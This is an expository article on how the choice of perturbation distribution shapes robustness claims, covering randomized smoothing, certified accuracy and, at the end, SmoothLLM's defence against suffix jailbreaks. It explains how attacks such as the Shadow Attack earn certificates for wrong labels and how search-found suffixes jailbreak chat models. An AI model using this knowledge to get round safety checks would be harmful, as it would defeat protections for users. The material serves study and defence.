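# The perturbation distribution as a hidden assumption in safety guarantees

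## What a perturbation test measures

In a perturbation test, a tester deliberately changes something in an AI system or its input and records what happens to the output. The change, or perturbation, can be to an input (some pixels of a photograph), to a prompt, or to a value the model computes on the way to its answer. Many safety claims rest on these tests. A developer may want to show that an image classifier gives the same answer when the picture is noisy, or that a chatbot still refuses dangerous requests when an attacker rewords them. A bank may need evidence that the reasons it gives for refusing a loan are the ones its model used. Researchers who study the inside of networks use perturbations to find which parts produce a given behaviour.

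Nobody can try every change, so the tester decides which changes to allow, how often to try each one, and how to combine the results into a verdict. The verdict holds only relative to those decisions. For example, the claim that a classifier withstands noise 97% of the time is incomplete unless it specifies which noise. Two careful testers can choose different noise and reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier without either making a mistake.

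### The systems under test

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, which calculate their outputs in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using stored constants called weights, applies a simple nonlinear step (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large body of examples, and after that the weights stay fixed. The values passed between layers, called activations, change with each input.

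A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on teaching these ideas to non-experts. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. In their survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the running total after layer $\ell$ as

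$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total once the attention term is in. That term, $\mathrm{Attn}$, is the joint output of several attention heads. A head calculates, for the current position in the text, how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, and copies in a mixture of their information weighted accordingly. The other term, from a block known as a multilayer perceptron, transforms each position separately.

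Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can replace one of them and let the later layers recompute from the new total. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". When they copy in one activation from the model's run on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, without changing the original prompt, the completion becomes "Paris".

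The network's last layer produces one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the software exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so only differences between logits matter. If the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "Rome", the model gives "Paris" $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the probability of "Rome". Tests on language models often use such a logit difference as their score.

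### The common form

The tests in this field look unlike one another, but they share a skeleton. The tester draws an unmodified input $x$ from a base distribution $D$, which might be a collection of photographs or a list of harmful requests. The tester then draws a perturbation $\delta$ according to a perturbation distribution $\Pi$, the rule that fixes how likely each change is, and applies it. A scoring function $s$ turns the model's response into a number, often just 1 for acceptable and 0 for not. An aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ condenses the scores into one figure, and the tester compares that figure with a threshold $\tau$:

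$$\text{pass if}\quad \mathcal{A}_{\,x\sim D,\ \delta\sim\Pi}\big[\,s(x,\delta)\,\big]\ \ge\ \tau .$$

Where a high score is bad news, as with successful attacks, the inequality turns round.

Researchers in separate fields have arrived at much the same breakdown. For tests on activations, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the target as $\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim D\times\Pi}[Y(X,I)]$, the mean of a bounded score over declared distributions of inputs and interventions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break down tests of explanations in a similar way. In adversarial testing, the attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate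 of a quantity that someone must first define by specifying a criterion of success, the conditions of the attack and a distribution over the attacker's goals.

The table applies the general form to four kinds of test. A certificate is a proved statement that a model's output keeps some property under specified changes. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Ablating an activation means replacing it with another value to remove the information it carries.

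| | Robustness certificate | Faithfulness test | Adversarial evaluation | Activation ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | Ordinary test images or prompts | Decisions in need of explanation | A list of harmful requests | Prompts that elicit one behaviour |
| Perturbation | Any change up to a fixed size | Removal or replacement of input features | Rewording, an added suffix, altered settings | Another value in place of chosen activations |
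| Score | Output keeps the property: yes or no | Shift in the model's score, set against the explanation | A judge's yes or no on the response | Amount of the behaviour that survives |
| Aggregation rule | Worst case | Usually the mean | Share of successes, from one try per request or the best of many | Usually the mean |
| Threshold | No exceptions | Often none; the better explanation wins | Often none; the lower rate wins | The researcher's choice, such as 90% |

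The bottom row is the least settled. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds in their proposed scheme for evaluating such work may lack theoretical grounding. When a test has no threshold, readers use another model's result as one, which is sound only if both results came from the same $D$ and $\Pi$.

### A system that fails beyond 3

A one-dimensional example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a single number $z$ describes the disturbance acting on a system, with $z = 0$ meaning no disturbance, and the system acts unsafely exactly when $z$ exceeds 3. We know everything about the system and only have to decide how to test it.

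One tester models the disturbance as Gaussian noise (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The failure rate is then the area of the curve beyond 3:

$$P(z > 3) = 1 - \Phi(3) \approx 0.00135,$$

or 0.135%, about one draw in 740. If the tester makes 1,000 draws, the chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-0.00135)^{1000} \approx 0.26$. Roughly one such test in four ends with a spotless record. What a spotless record of 1,000 draws supports, at 95% confidence, is a failure rate below about 0.3%, because a system that failed 0.3% of the time would get through unscathed only 5% of the time.

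A second tester uses a standard deviation of 2. The danger point is now only 1.5 standard deviations out, and the failure rate is 6.7%, about fifty times higher. A third draws $z$ uniformly from the interval $[-2, 2]$ and gets a failure rate of exactly 0. A fourth checks the worst case over all disturbances up to a given radius, without assigning probabilities. The system passes at radius 2 and fails at radius 4.

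All these results are correct, but each misleads in a different way if someone reads it as saying that the system is safe. The first tester saw no failures by chance, and more draws would fix this, since about 2,200 give a 95% chance of at least one failure. More draws would not help the third tester, who could run the test for a century without producing a disturbance above 2. Statistical confidence covers only the gap between the sample and the chosen distribution. The chosen distribution may also differ from the real one, and mathematical bounds can carry a result from one to the other only with a stated limit on how far apart they are.

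### Set, distribution and aggregation rule

Phrases such as "robust to noise of size 4" conflate three things that are separate in the toy example: the perturbation set, the perturbation distribution and the aggregation rule. The perturbation set is the collection of allowed changes, here the interval $[-4, 4]$. The perturbation distribution assigns weights to those changes. Uniform weights on $[-4, 4]$ give a failure rate of 12.5%, whereas the standard Gaussian cut off at $\pm 4$ gives 0.13%, almost a hundredfold difference on the same set. Changing the aggregation rule can reverse the verdict even when the set and distribution stay fixed. Under the standard Gaussian, a requirement that 99% of disturbances be harmless is met, but a requirement of 99.9% is not.

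Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make the separation explicit. Let $\Delta$ be the set, $\mathfrak{r}$ a distribution over it, and $\ell(\delta)$ the model's loss under change $\delta$, where a higher loss is worse. Three common aggregation rules are then

$$\text{mean:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}[\ell(\delta)]$$

$$\text{high percentile:}\quad \min\{u : P_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}[\ell(\delta) > u] \le \rho\}$$

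$$\text{worst case:}\quad \sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(\delta).$$

The percentile rule excludes the worst share $\rho$ of the changes and takes the highest loss among the rest. A worst-case claim depends only on the set of changes, while average and percentile claims also depend on the distribution $\mathfrak{r}$, though the wording of a percentile claim can suggest otherwise. For example, Robey and colleagues train classifiers to be robust to 99% of the points around an image, but "99% of the points" has no meaning until the points have weights. They offer the uniform distribution as an example.

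Even with $\rho = 0$, the percentile rule is weaker than a worst-case check because it allows failures that have probability zero. A system that failed only at $z = 1.7$ would pass every test with Gaussian or uniform noise but fail a worst-case check at radius 2.

Real classifiers show the same spread as the toy example. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ResNet18, a standard image classifier, after training it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used a single perturbation set, in which every pixel value may move by up to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and varied only how they picked changes from it. The figures cover images that the network classified correctly before any change.

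| How the change arises | Still correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% |
| Laplace noise | 95.13% |
| Noise from a distribution fitted so as to cause errors | 76.29% |
| Attack that follows the network's gradients for three steps | 3.10% |
| AutoAttack, a stronger standard attack | 0.00% |

This classifier looks robust in the first row and worthless in the last. Robey and colleagues cite research suggesting that this happens because the harmful changes fill regions of very small volume around each image. Random noise seldom lands in those regions, but a search that uses the network's gradients finds them directly. The size of the set also affects the score under attack much more than the score under random noise. In another of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, enlarging the allowed change from 4 steps to 16 lowered the score under uniform noise from 99.71%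 to 97.26% and the score under a ten-step attack from 34.91% to 0.05%.

Both attack rows in the table are attempts to find the worst case, and the weaker attack finds no failure for 3% of the images. An attack can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but not finding one proves very little. Proving that a whole set contains no failure requires a certificate.

The fitted distribution in the fourth row supports a claim between an average and a worst case. Wang and colleagues define a score as the lowest average over a family of distributions on the same set. They prove that it is no lower than the worst case and no higher than the average under any single member of the family. If the family contains every distribution, including those that put all their weight on one change, the score equals the worst case. In the toy example, the distribution with the lowest average puts all its weight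 on $z = 3.5$. A worst-case claim is therefore an average claim in which an opponent picks the distribution. The 76.29% is only an estimate of the true minimum. In a companion experiment on the same classifier, the estimate varied between about 65% and 84%, depending on which inputs the fitted noise could use.

Whether a claim should rest on average or worst-case robustness depends on where the changes come from. Vibration in a camera mount isn't aimed at the system's weaknesses, so an average over realistic vibration reasonably summarises the risk. Someone trying to defeat the system will search for those weaknesses, and a good average gives little assurance against them. Training on randomly perturbed inputs can raise average robustness while leaving worst-case robustness near zero, as *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) notes of an earlier defence.

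### Where the choice sits

Much depends on the distribution, but the sentence that people quote may leave it out. The tester has usually written it down somewhere else.

Software defaults sometimes determine the perturbation distribution. The SHAP library divides a model's prediction among its input features, which requires simulating a feature's absence by averaging over other values. In its tool for decision-tree models, the setting for how to do this defaults to "auto". Under that default, SHAP takes the substitute values from a background dataset if the user passes one, and otherwise relies on counts of how many training examples went down each branch of the trees. The distribution used for the explanation therefore depends on one optional argument. In another library, Captum, *Feature Ablation* replaces features with zero unless the user specifies another value, according to its documentation,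 and zero may mean a black pixel in a photograph or no income in a loan file.

The choice of dataset can also determine the perturbation. Researchers who believe they have found a circuit, a subset of a network's components that produces some behaviour, often test it by replacing the activations of everything outside it with averages over a set of prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examines a well-known circuit in this way and finds that its measured faithfulness rises steadily with the number of prompts in the averaging set. Dataset size is usually reported in the methods section, and few readers would treat it as part of the claim.

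In other tests, the result depends on a single noise parameter. Asiaee took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and built simplified versions of it, which kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. The test swaps activations between two images, in both the original network and a simplified one, and checks whether the two networks still give the same answer. Each kept unit is swapped with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, the best simplified version agreed with the original 68.9% of the time, and none of the twelve simplified versions reached the 90% threshold. At $p = 0.1$, that same version agreed 99.0% of the time, and several others also passed. "Changing $p$ changes the claim being certified", writes Asiaee, who recommends reporting results for a small family of distributions, from mild to severe. Larger samples would make both figures more precise but would not bring them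 closer together. By the standard bound that Asiaee uses, estimating an average to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\alpha$ takes at most $\ln(2/\alpha)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ runs, or about 18,400 for one percentage point at 95%.

Even a formula can leave the place blank. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a set of components $S$ for a behaviour as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[M(\text{model with } S \text{ replaced})\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[M(\text{original model})\big]},$$

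where $M$ measures performance on the behaviour. The replacements are "some reference values". Two laboratories could follow the definition to the letter, one using zeros and the other using activations from unrelated prompts, and publish different necessities for the same components.

In adversarial evaluations, the equivalents of the perturbation distribution are the list of harmful requests and settings such as the system prompt or sampling temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that studies in this area tend to go from a loose notion of safety to attack methods and tables of success rates without defining the quantity those rates are supposed to estimate.

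According to Wang and colleagues, work on average-case robustness has assumed a known, fixed perturbation distribution ever since the first formal definition. The usual Gaussian and uniform choices were "merely illustrative", and assessors were supposed to replace them with a distribution justified by evidence from the application. Often no such evidence exists, so assessors understandably keep the illustrative distribution.

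## Certificates against a fixed set of input changes

A robustness certificate is a worst-case claim, so everything depends on the set of changes that it covers. In research on images this set is almost always a norm ball, meaning all changes up to some size, where a norm is a rule for measuring size. If a change $\delta$ moves the $d$ pixel values of an image by $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_d$, the usual norms are

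$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,$$

known as L1, L2 and L-infinity. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Moving one value by 0.5 is a change of size 0.5 in all three norms. Moving 100 values by 0.05 each also has L2 size 0.5, but its L1 size is 5 and its L-infinity size only 0.05. An L1 ball therefore leaves room for a strong change only in a few places, while an L-infinity ball allows a weak change everywhere at once. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of scale for photographs: an L2 radius of 1 is enough to move one pixel by all 255 steps of brightness, 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

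A certificate of radius $r$ for a classifier $F$ at an image $x$ is a proof that $F(x+\delta)=F(x)$ for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le r$. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate of at least a given radius. This figure is a worst case over changes but an average over images, so it still depends on the base distribution. For example, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs is no evidence about a hospital's scans.

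### Proof by search and proof by bounds

Exact verifiers turn the network into a system of logical or linear constraints and search it for an input change that flips the label. Their answer is right if they finish, but they rarely finish on large networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact verifier that had scaled past about 100,000 activations.

Conservative verifiers either prove the claim or decline, and they sometimes decline when the claim is true. Interval bound propagation is the simplest kind. It starts from the range that each pixel value can take and calculates, layer by layer, a range for each activation. Suppose a tiny network receives the values $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.2$, and each may move by 0.1. One unit computes $a=x_1+x_2$, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Another computes $b=x_1-x_2$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The network gives the right label whenever $a-b$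 is positive. Based on the intervals alone, $a-b$ could be as low as $0.5-0.5=0$, so the verifier declines. But $a-b$ equals $2x_2$, which is always at least 0.2. The verifier misses this because it doesn't track that the same $x_1$ enters both units.

These errors grow with network depth. Tighter methods track linear relations between activations as well as ranges, but need more computation. Developers also commonly train the network so that its bounds are narrow. CROWN-IBP, a training method from 2019, does both.

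Another approach limits how fast the output can change. If a score $f$ never changes by more than $K$ times the L2 size of the input change, and its sign decides the label, then no input change smaller than $|f(x)|/K$ can flip the label. The easy way to get $K$ for a whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that the product can be so large that the radius $|f(x)|/K$ is almost zero. They build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its L2 size, so each such layer contributes a factor of exactly 1.

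### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee applies to that vote. The proof assumes nothing about the network's internals, so the method works for networks of any size. Researchers have since adapted it to text prompts. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues is as follows, here with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.5$ added to every pixel value.

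1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent answer, say "cat".
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for "cat". Suppose there are 99,000. The copies must be fresh because a class picked for doing well in one sample will look slightly too good in that same sample.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the true probability of "cat" that holds with 99.9% confidence. Here it is about 0.989. If the bound is not above 0.5, abstain.
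4. Return "cat" with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$, which is just under 1.15.

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. Half the curve lies below 0 and 99% below 2.33, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.33$. The 99.9% confidence accounts only for chance in the noise draws. It also limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$, since even 100,000 unanimous votes support a probability of only 0.99993.

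In the general form, $p_A$ is the probability that the network gives the leading class on a noisy copy and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The majority answer cannot change within the L2 radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Testers usually replace $p_B$ by its largest possible value, $1-p_A$, which reduces the formula to the $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ of step 4.

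The proof imagines the worst network that fits the votes. When an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know what share $p$ of the old cloud the network calls "cat", but not where those points are. The most damaging arrangement puts the "not cat" points wherever the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio of densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$, so the worst network has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. After the move, "cat" keeps the share

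$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half exactly as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can do better from the vote probabilities alone. For any longer change, some network with the same probabilities would switch its answer.

### The noise is a design choice

The noise level $\sigma=0.5$ is not a forecast of the disturbances that the classifier will meet. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, noise at this level has a typical L2 size of about 28, more than twenty times the certified radius.

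The one-dimensional system that fails beyond 3 shows the difference. If its testers use their Gaussian noise for smoothing, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, they find $p=0.99865$ and $p=0.933$, which give radii of $1\times3=3$ and $2\times1.5=3$. The certificate is the same even though the two failure rates differed fiftyfold. It is also exact, because this system has the flat boundary that is the worst case in the proof.

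In randomized smoothing, the noise is part of the system being tested. The assumption about the world is that any change to the image, whatever its source, stays inside the ball. The guarantee holds for every change within the ball, however an attacker chooses among them, but it doesn't cover changes outside the ball, no matter how many noise samples are taken.

The guarantee also covers only the vote, so a developer who certifies the vote and then deploys the bare network to save computation has no certificate. The computation can be substantial. On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Predicting from 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images. The certificate rules out a different answer but not an abstention, so an attacker can raise that share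 without leaving the certified ball by moving an image to where the vote is nearly tied.

### The shape of the noise decides the norm

Gaussian noise certifies an L2 ball because its cloud is round. Uniform noise, which draws each pixel's change evenly from $[-\lambda,\lambda]$, fills a cube. Shifting the cube by $\delta$ leaves at most a share $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$ of it uncovered, since each coordinate contributes $|\delta_i|/(2\lambda)$ at most. In the worst case the leading class loses all of that, and its majority survives if $p-\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)>\tfrac12$. The certified L1 radius is therefore

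$$R_1=2\lambda\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

A Gaussian certificate also covers an L1 ball of radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, because the L2 size of a change never exceeds its L1 size. To compare Gaussian and uniform noise fairly, we can give both the same variance per pixel value. Uniform noise has variance $\lambda^2/3$, so $\sigma=0.5$ corresponds to $\lambda=0.866$.

| Probability $p$ of the leading class | L1 radius, Gaussian noise | L1 radius, uniform noise |
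|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 0.86 |

Uniform noise gives a larger certified radius than Gaussian noise when the probability $p$ is below about 0.93, and a smaller one above that. The uniform radius cannot exceed $\lambda$, while the Gaussian radius keeps growing as $p$ approaches 1.

The formula also quantifies the gap between random noise and an attacker. Wang and colleagues' ResNet18 stayed correct 97% of the time under uniform noise of up to 16 steps per pixel value. For an image with $p=0.97$, a vote over noisy copies of this kind is certified only up to an L1 size of $2\times16\times0.47\approx15$ steps. This limit applies to the sum of changes across the whole image, so changing a single pixel value by 15 steps would use all of it.

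The table holds $p$ fixed, but in practice $p$ also changes with the noise. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at L1 radius 1 with uniform noise, against 40% for the best earlier method, which used Laplace noise. For a simple fully connected network, they found the same accuracy under Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise of equal variance. For a modern image network, accuracy was much higher under uniform noise, and they attribute more of the improvement to this higher accuracy than to their better formula. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, found almost no effect of noise shape on $p$ in their CIFAR-10 experiments, so the effect probably depends on the network and its training. Comparing noise at equal variance is only a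 convention, and Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, argue for comparing methods at equal accuracy on unmodified images, because that accuracy is what a user gives up.

Yang and colleagues give a general rule that covers these cases. They show that for an input whose class barely wins the vote, the best noise has a shape known in physics as the Wulff crystal of the ball to be certified, which is a sphere for an L2 ball and a cube for an L1 ball. The tester has to pick the set of input changes first because the best noise depends on it.

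### What high dimension costs

L-infinity balls are the most popular sets in attack research, and smoothing handles them badly. A change that moves all $d$ pixel values by $\varepsilon$ has L2 size $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so a Gaussian certificate of L2 radius $R$ covers an L-infinity radius of only $R/\sqrt d$. Take $R=1.16$, the Gaussian value for $p=0.99$:

- For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the L-infinity radius is about 0.021, or 5 steps out of 255.
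- For an ImageNet photograph at the usual size, with 150,528 values, it is about 0.003, or three quarters of one step.

If pixel values come in whole steps, the second ball contains no image except the original.

Better noise cannot fix this. Kumar and colleagues consider any symmetric noise that has a continuous distribution and disturbs each pixel value independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $p_B=1-p_A$, their upper limit on the L-infinity radius is

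$$r_\infty\le\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d\,(1-p_A)}}.$$

At $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, this limit is 0.064 for CIFAR-10 and 0.009 for ImageNet, so no noise of this type improves on the Gaussian by more than a factor of about three. The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the pixel values. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, leaving a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt d$, while a shift of $\varepsilon$ in every pixel adds $\varepsilon d$. A shift of roughly $\sigma/\sqrt d$ per pixel is therefore enough to outweigh the noise. Uniform noise does worse, with a limit of $2\lambda/d$.

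Yang and colleagues extend the negative result to noise that varies from image to image, as long as the smoothing leaves well-separated images distinguishable. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a different definition of robustness and reaches a compatible conclusion, that Gaussian noise is close to the least noise any method could use to certify robustness to L2 or L-infinity changes.

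These theorems leave two possible ways around their limits. One is to use more noise on larger images. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution photograph stays recognisable under noise that would make a small one unrecognisable, which could offset the factor of $\sqrt d$. Kumar and colleagues reply that pixel values have a fixed range, so very strong noise lowers accuracy. The early ImageNet results are consistent with that reply. With $\sigma=1$, Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of photographs at L2 radius 3, which corresponds to an L-infinity radius of about 2 steps. Accuracy on unmodified photographs fell to 44%.

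The other option is to measure more than the votes. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also estimates how the vote shares change as the image moves slightly, which rules out some of the worst-case networks. In principle, enough information of this kind would recover the exact safe region and avoid the impossibility results. Using the first derivative alone considerably enlarged the certified L1 radii and the radii for changes to one colour channel, but enlarged the general L2 radii only slightly.

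### When the ball does not match the meaning

A perturbation ball is useful if it contains all the input changes that should not affect the model's output, and only those. Two studies from 2020 each tested one of these requirements.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes inside the ball that alter the true label. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a CROWN-IBP network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. An automated procedure altered 100 test digits within that radius to look like other digits, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled the images. For 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of the people who labelled them agreed on a new digit. The network mostly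 kept its old answer, as its certificate required. It agreed with the people on 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones.

The 87% figure was correctly proved for the original test labels. It was misleading only if readers assumed that no change inside the ball alters the digit. A smaller radius avoids this problem but leaves larger harmless changes uncovered. No single radius can exclude every change that alters the meaning and cover every harmless one, because the distance to the nearest image with a different meaning varies by image and direction.

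MNIST is an extreme case because its radii are so large. For ImageNet, certified radii are around 1 to 3, while Tramèr and colleagues show a change of L2 size 19 that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. Small objects are more vulnerable because a modest change can cover them. For most photographs, though, the certified ball is more likely to be too small than too large.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) presents the Shadow Attack, which exploits changes outside the set that a certificate covers. The attack makes a large but smooth change that keeps the colour balance, so the result looks like the same photograph in slightly different light. It also searches for an image whose noisy copies are consistently given the same wrong label, because the classifier then issues a certificate for its mistake. In one example, a smoothed classifier labelled a black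 swan as a hook.

| Noise $\sigma$ | CIFAR-10, natural images | CIFAR-10, attack images | ImageNet, natural images | ImageNet, attack images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger certified radii than the natural images. On ImageNet this was true only at the lowest noise level, though the attack there tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save computation. CROWN-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 were also vulnerable. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, about 33% of attack images received a certified wrong label, while 28 to 29% of natural images received a certified correct label.

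Ghiasi and colleagues accept that the certificates remain technically correct, since the attack images lie outside the balls around the originals. But a user who receives an image does not have the original to compare it with. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is right. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything would get a certificate for every image. They add that publishing the radii helps attackers by showing them which changes are too small to alter the label.

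### Other sets

One response is to certify a set that describes a specific attack. *CertMask* (2025) does this for stickers. Its set contains every square patch that covers 1%, 2% or 3% of an ImageNet photograph, at any position and with any content. Such a change can be very large in all three norms. The set reasonably models an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign, and it excludes faint changes to the whole image.

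Another approach is to certify several norms at once. Nandi and colleagues run a Gaussian vote and a uniform vote on each image. If the two votes agree, they keep the larger radius in each norm, and if the votes conflict, they abstain. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, this raised the average certified L1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783, left the L2 figure at 0.742, and slightly improved accuracy on unmodified images. The combined guarantee is a little weaker than an ordinary one because, between the smaller and larger radius, an attacker may be able to change one vote's answer and force an abstention.

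Ordinary Gaussian smoothing treats all directions alike, but researchers have also worked on extending it to regions other than balls, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes. A more ambitious approach would learn the set from examples of changes that people consider harmless. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect distance measure for this purpose is as hard as solving the original classification task. If a measure always put images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Learned sets may still fit better than balls, but the proof then depends on a second model that nobody has certified.

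### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most published progress is still on norm balls. In the table below, the L-infinity results come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which compares its method with earlier ones such as SortNet. The L2 results come from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026).

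| Images and set | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity radius 2/255 | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity radius 8/255 | 35.84% (SortNet: 40.39%) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 radius 0.75 | 44.3% |
| ImageNet, L2 radius 1.5 | 32.7% |

Robustness reduces accuracy on unmodified images. The network behind the first row labels 79.21% of them correctly, while the one certified at 35.84% labels only 53.69% correctly. Progress at large radii has been slow. At L2 radius 2 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved 19% certified accuracy in 2019, and the hybrid-convolution method reaches 24.8%.

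No single technique is best in every setting. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come from networks with a limited rate of change, a family that includes SortNet. Hu and colleagues scaled networks of this kind to between one and two billion parameters and gained up to 8 percentage points over their predecessors on ImageNet at L2 radius 1, with proofs that involve no sampling. Among the methods compared in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), smoothing still gives the best results on ImageNet when a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, cleans each copy before the vote, but it takes 9 to 12 times as long as the method proposed there.

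The perturbation sets have changed much less than the certification methods. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) still trains CROWN-IBP at 8/255 and smooths with $\sigma=0.25$ at 99.9% confidence. The distillation study also reports a certified accuracy of 93.98% on MNIST at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. At that radius, an automated procedure by Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit people saw in 21% of the images it tried. If one of those images is certified, the classifier is guaranteed to keep the original label and therefore misclassify the altered digit.

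## Certificates and probability bounds for language models

A token can't change slightly the way a pixel can, so certificates for language models usually count edits. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length (or the L0 size of the change) is the number of positions at which they differ, counted in characters or tokens. A certificate can instead assume that the attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix of limited length.

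Both options define a perturbation set, and a certificate covers every change in the set. Other guarantees bound the probability of a bad response over a declared distribution of prompts. People call these certificates too, but even if 99% of prompts get a safe response, an attacker needs only one prompt from the other 1%.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a suffix to the request, often a string of gibberish found by a search program. *SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts randomized smoothing to defend against these attacks. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge marks each response as jailbroken or not, and the user gets one of the responses that match the majority verdict. An attack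 therefore succeeds only if it still works in more than half of the copies.

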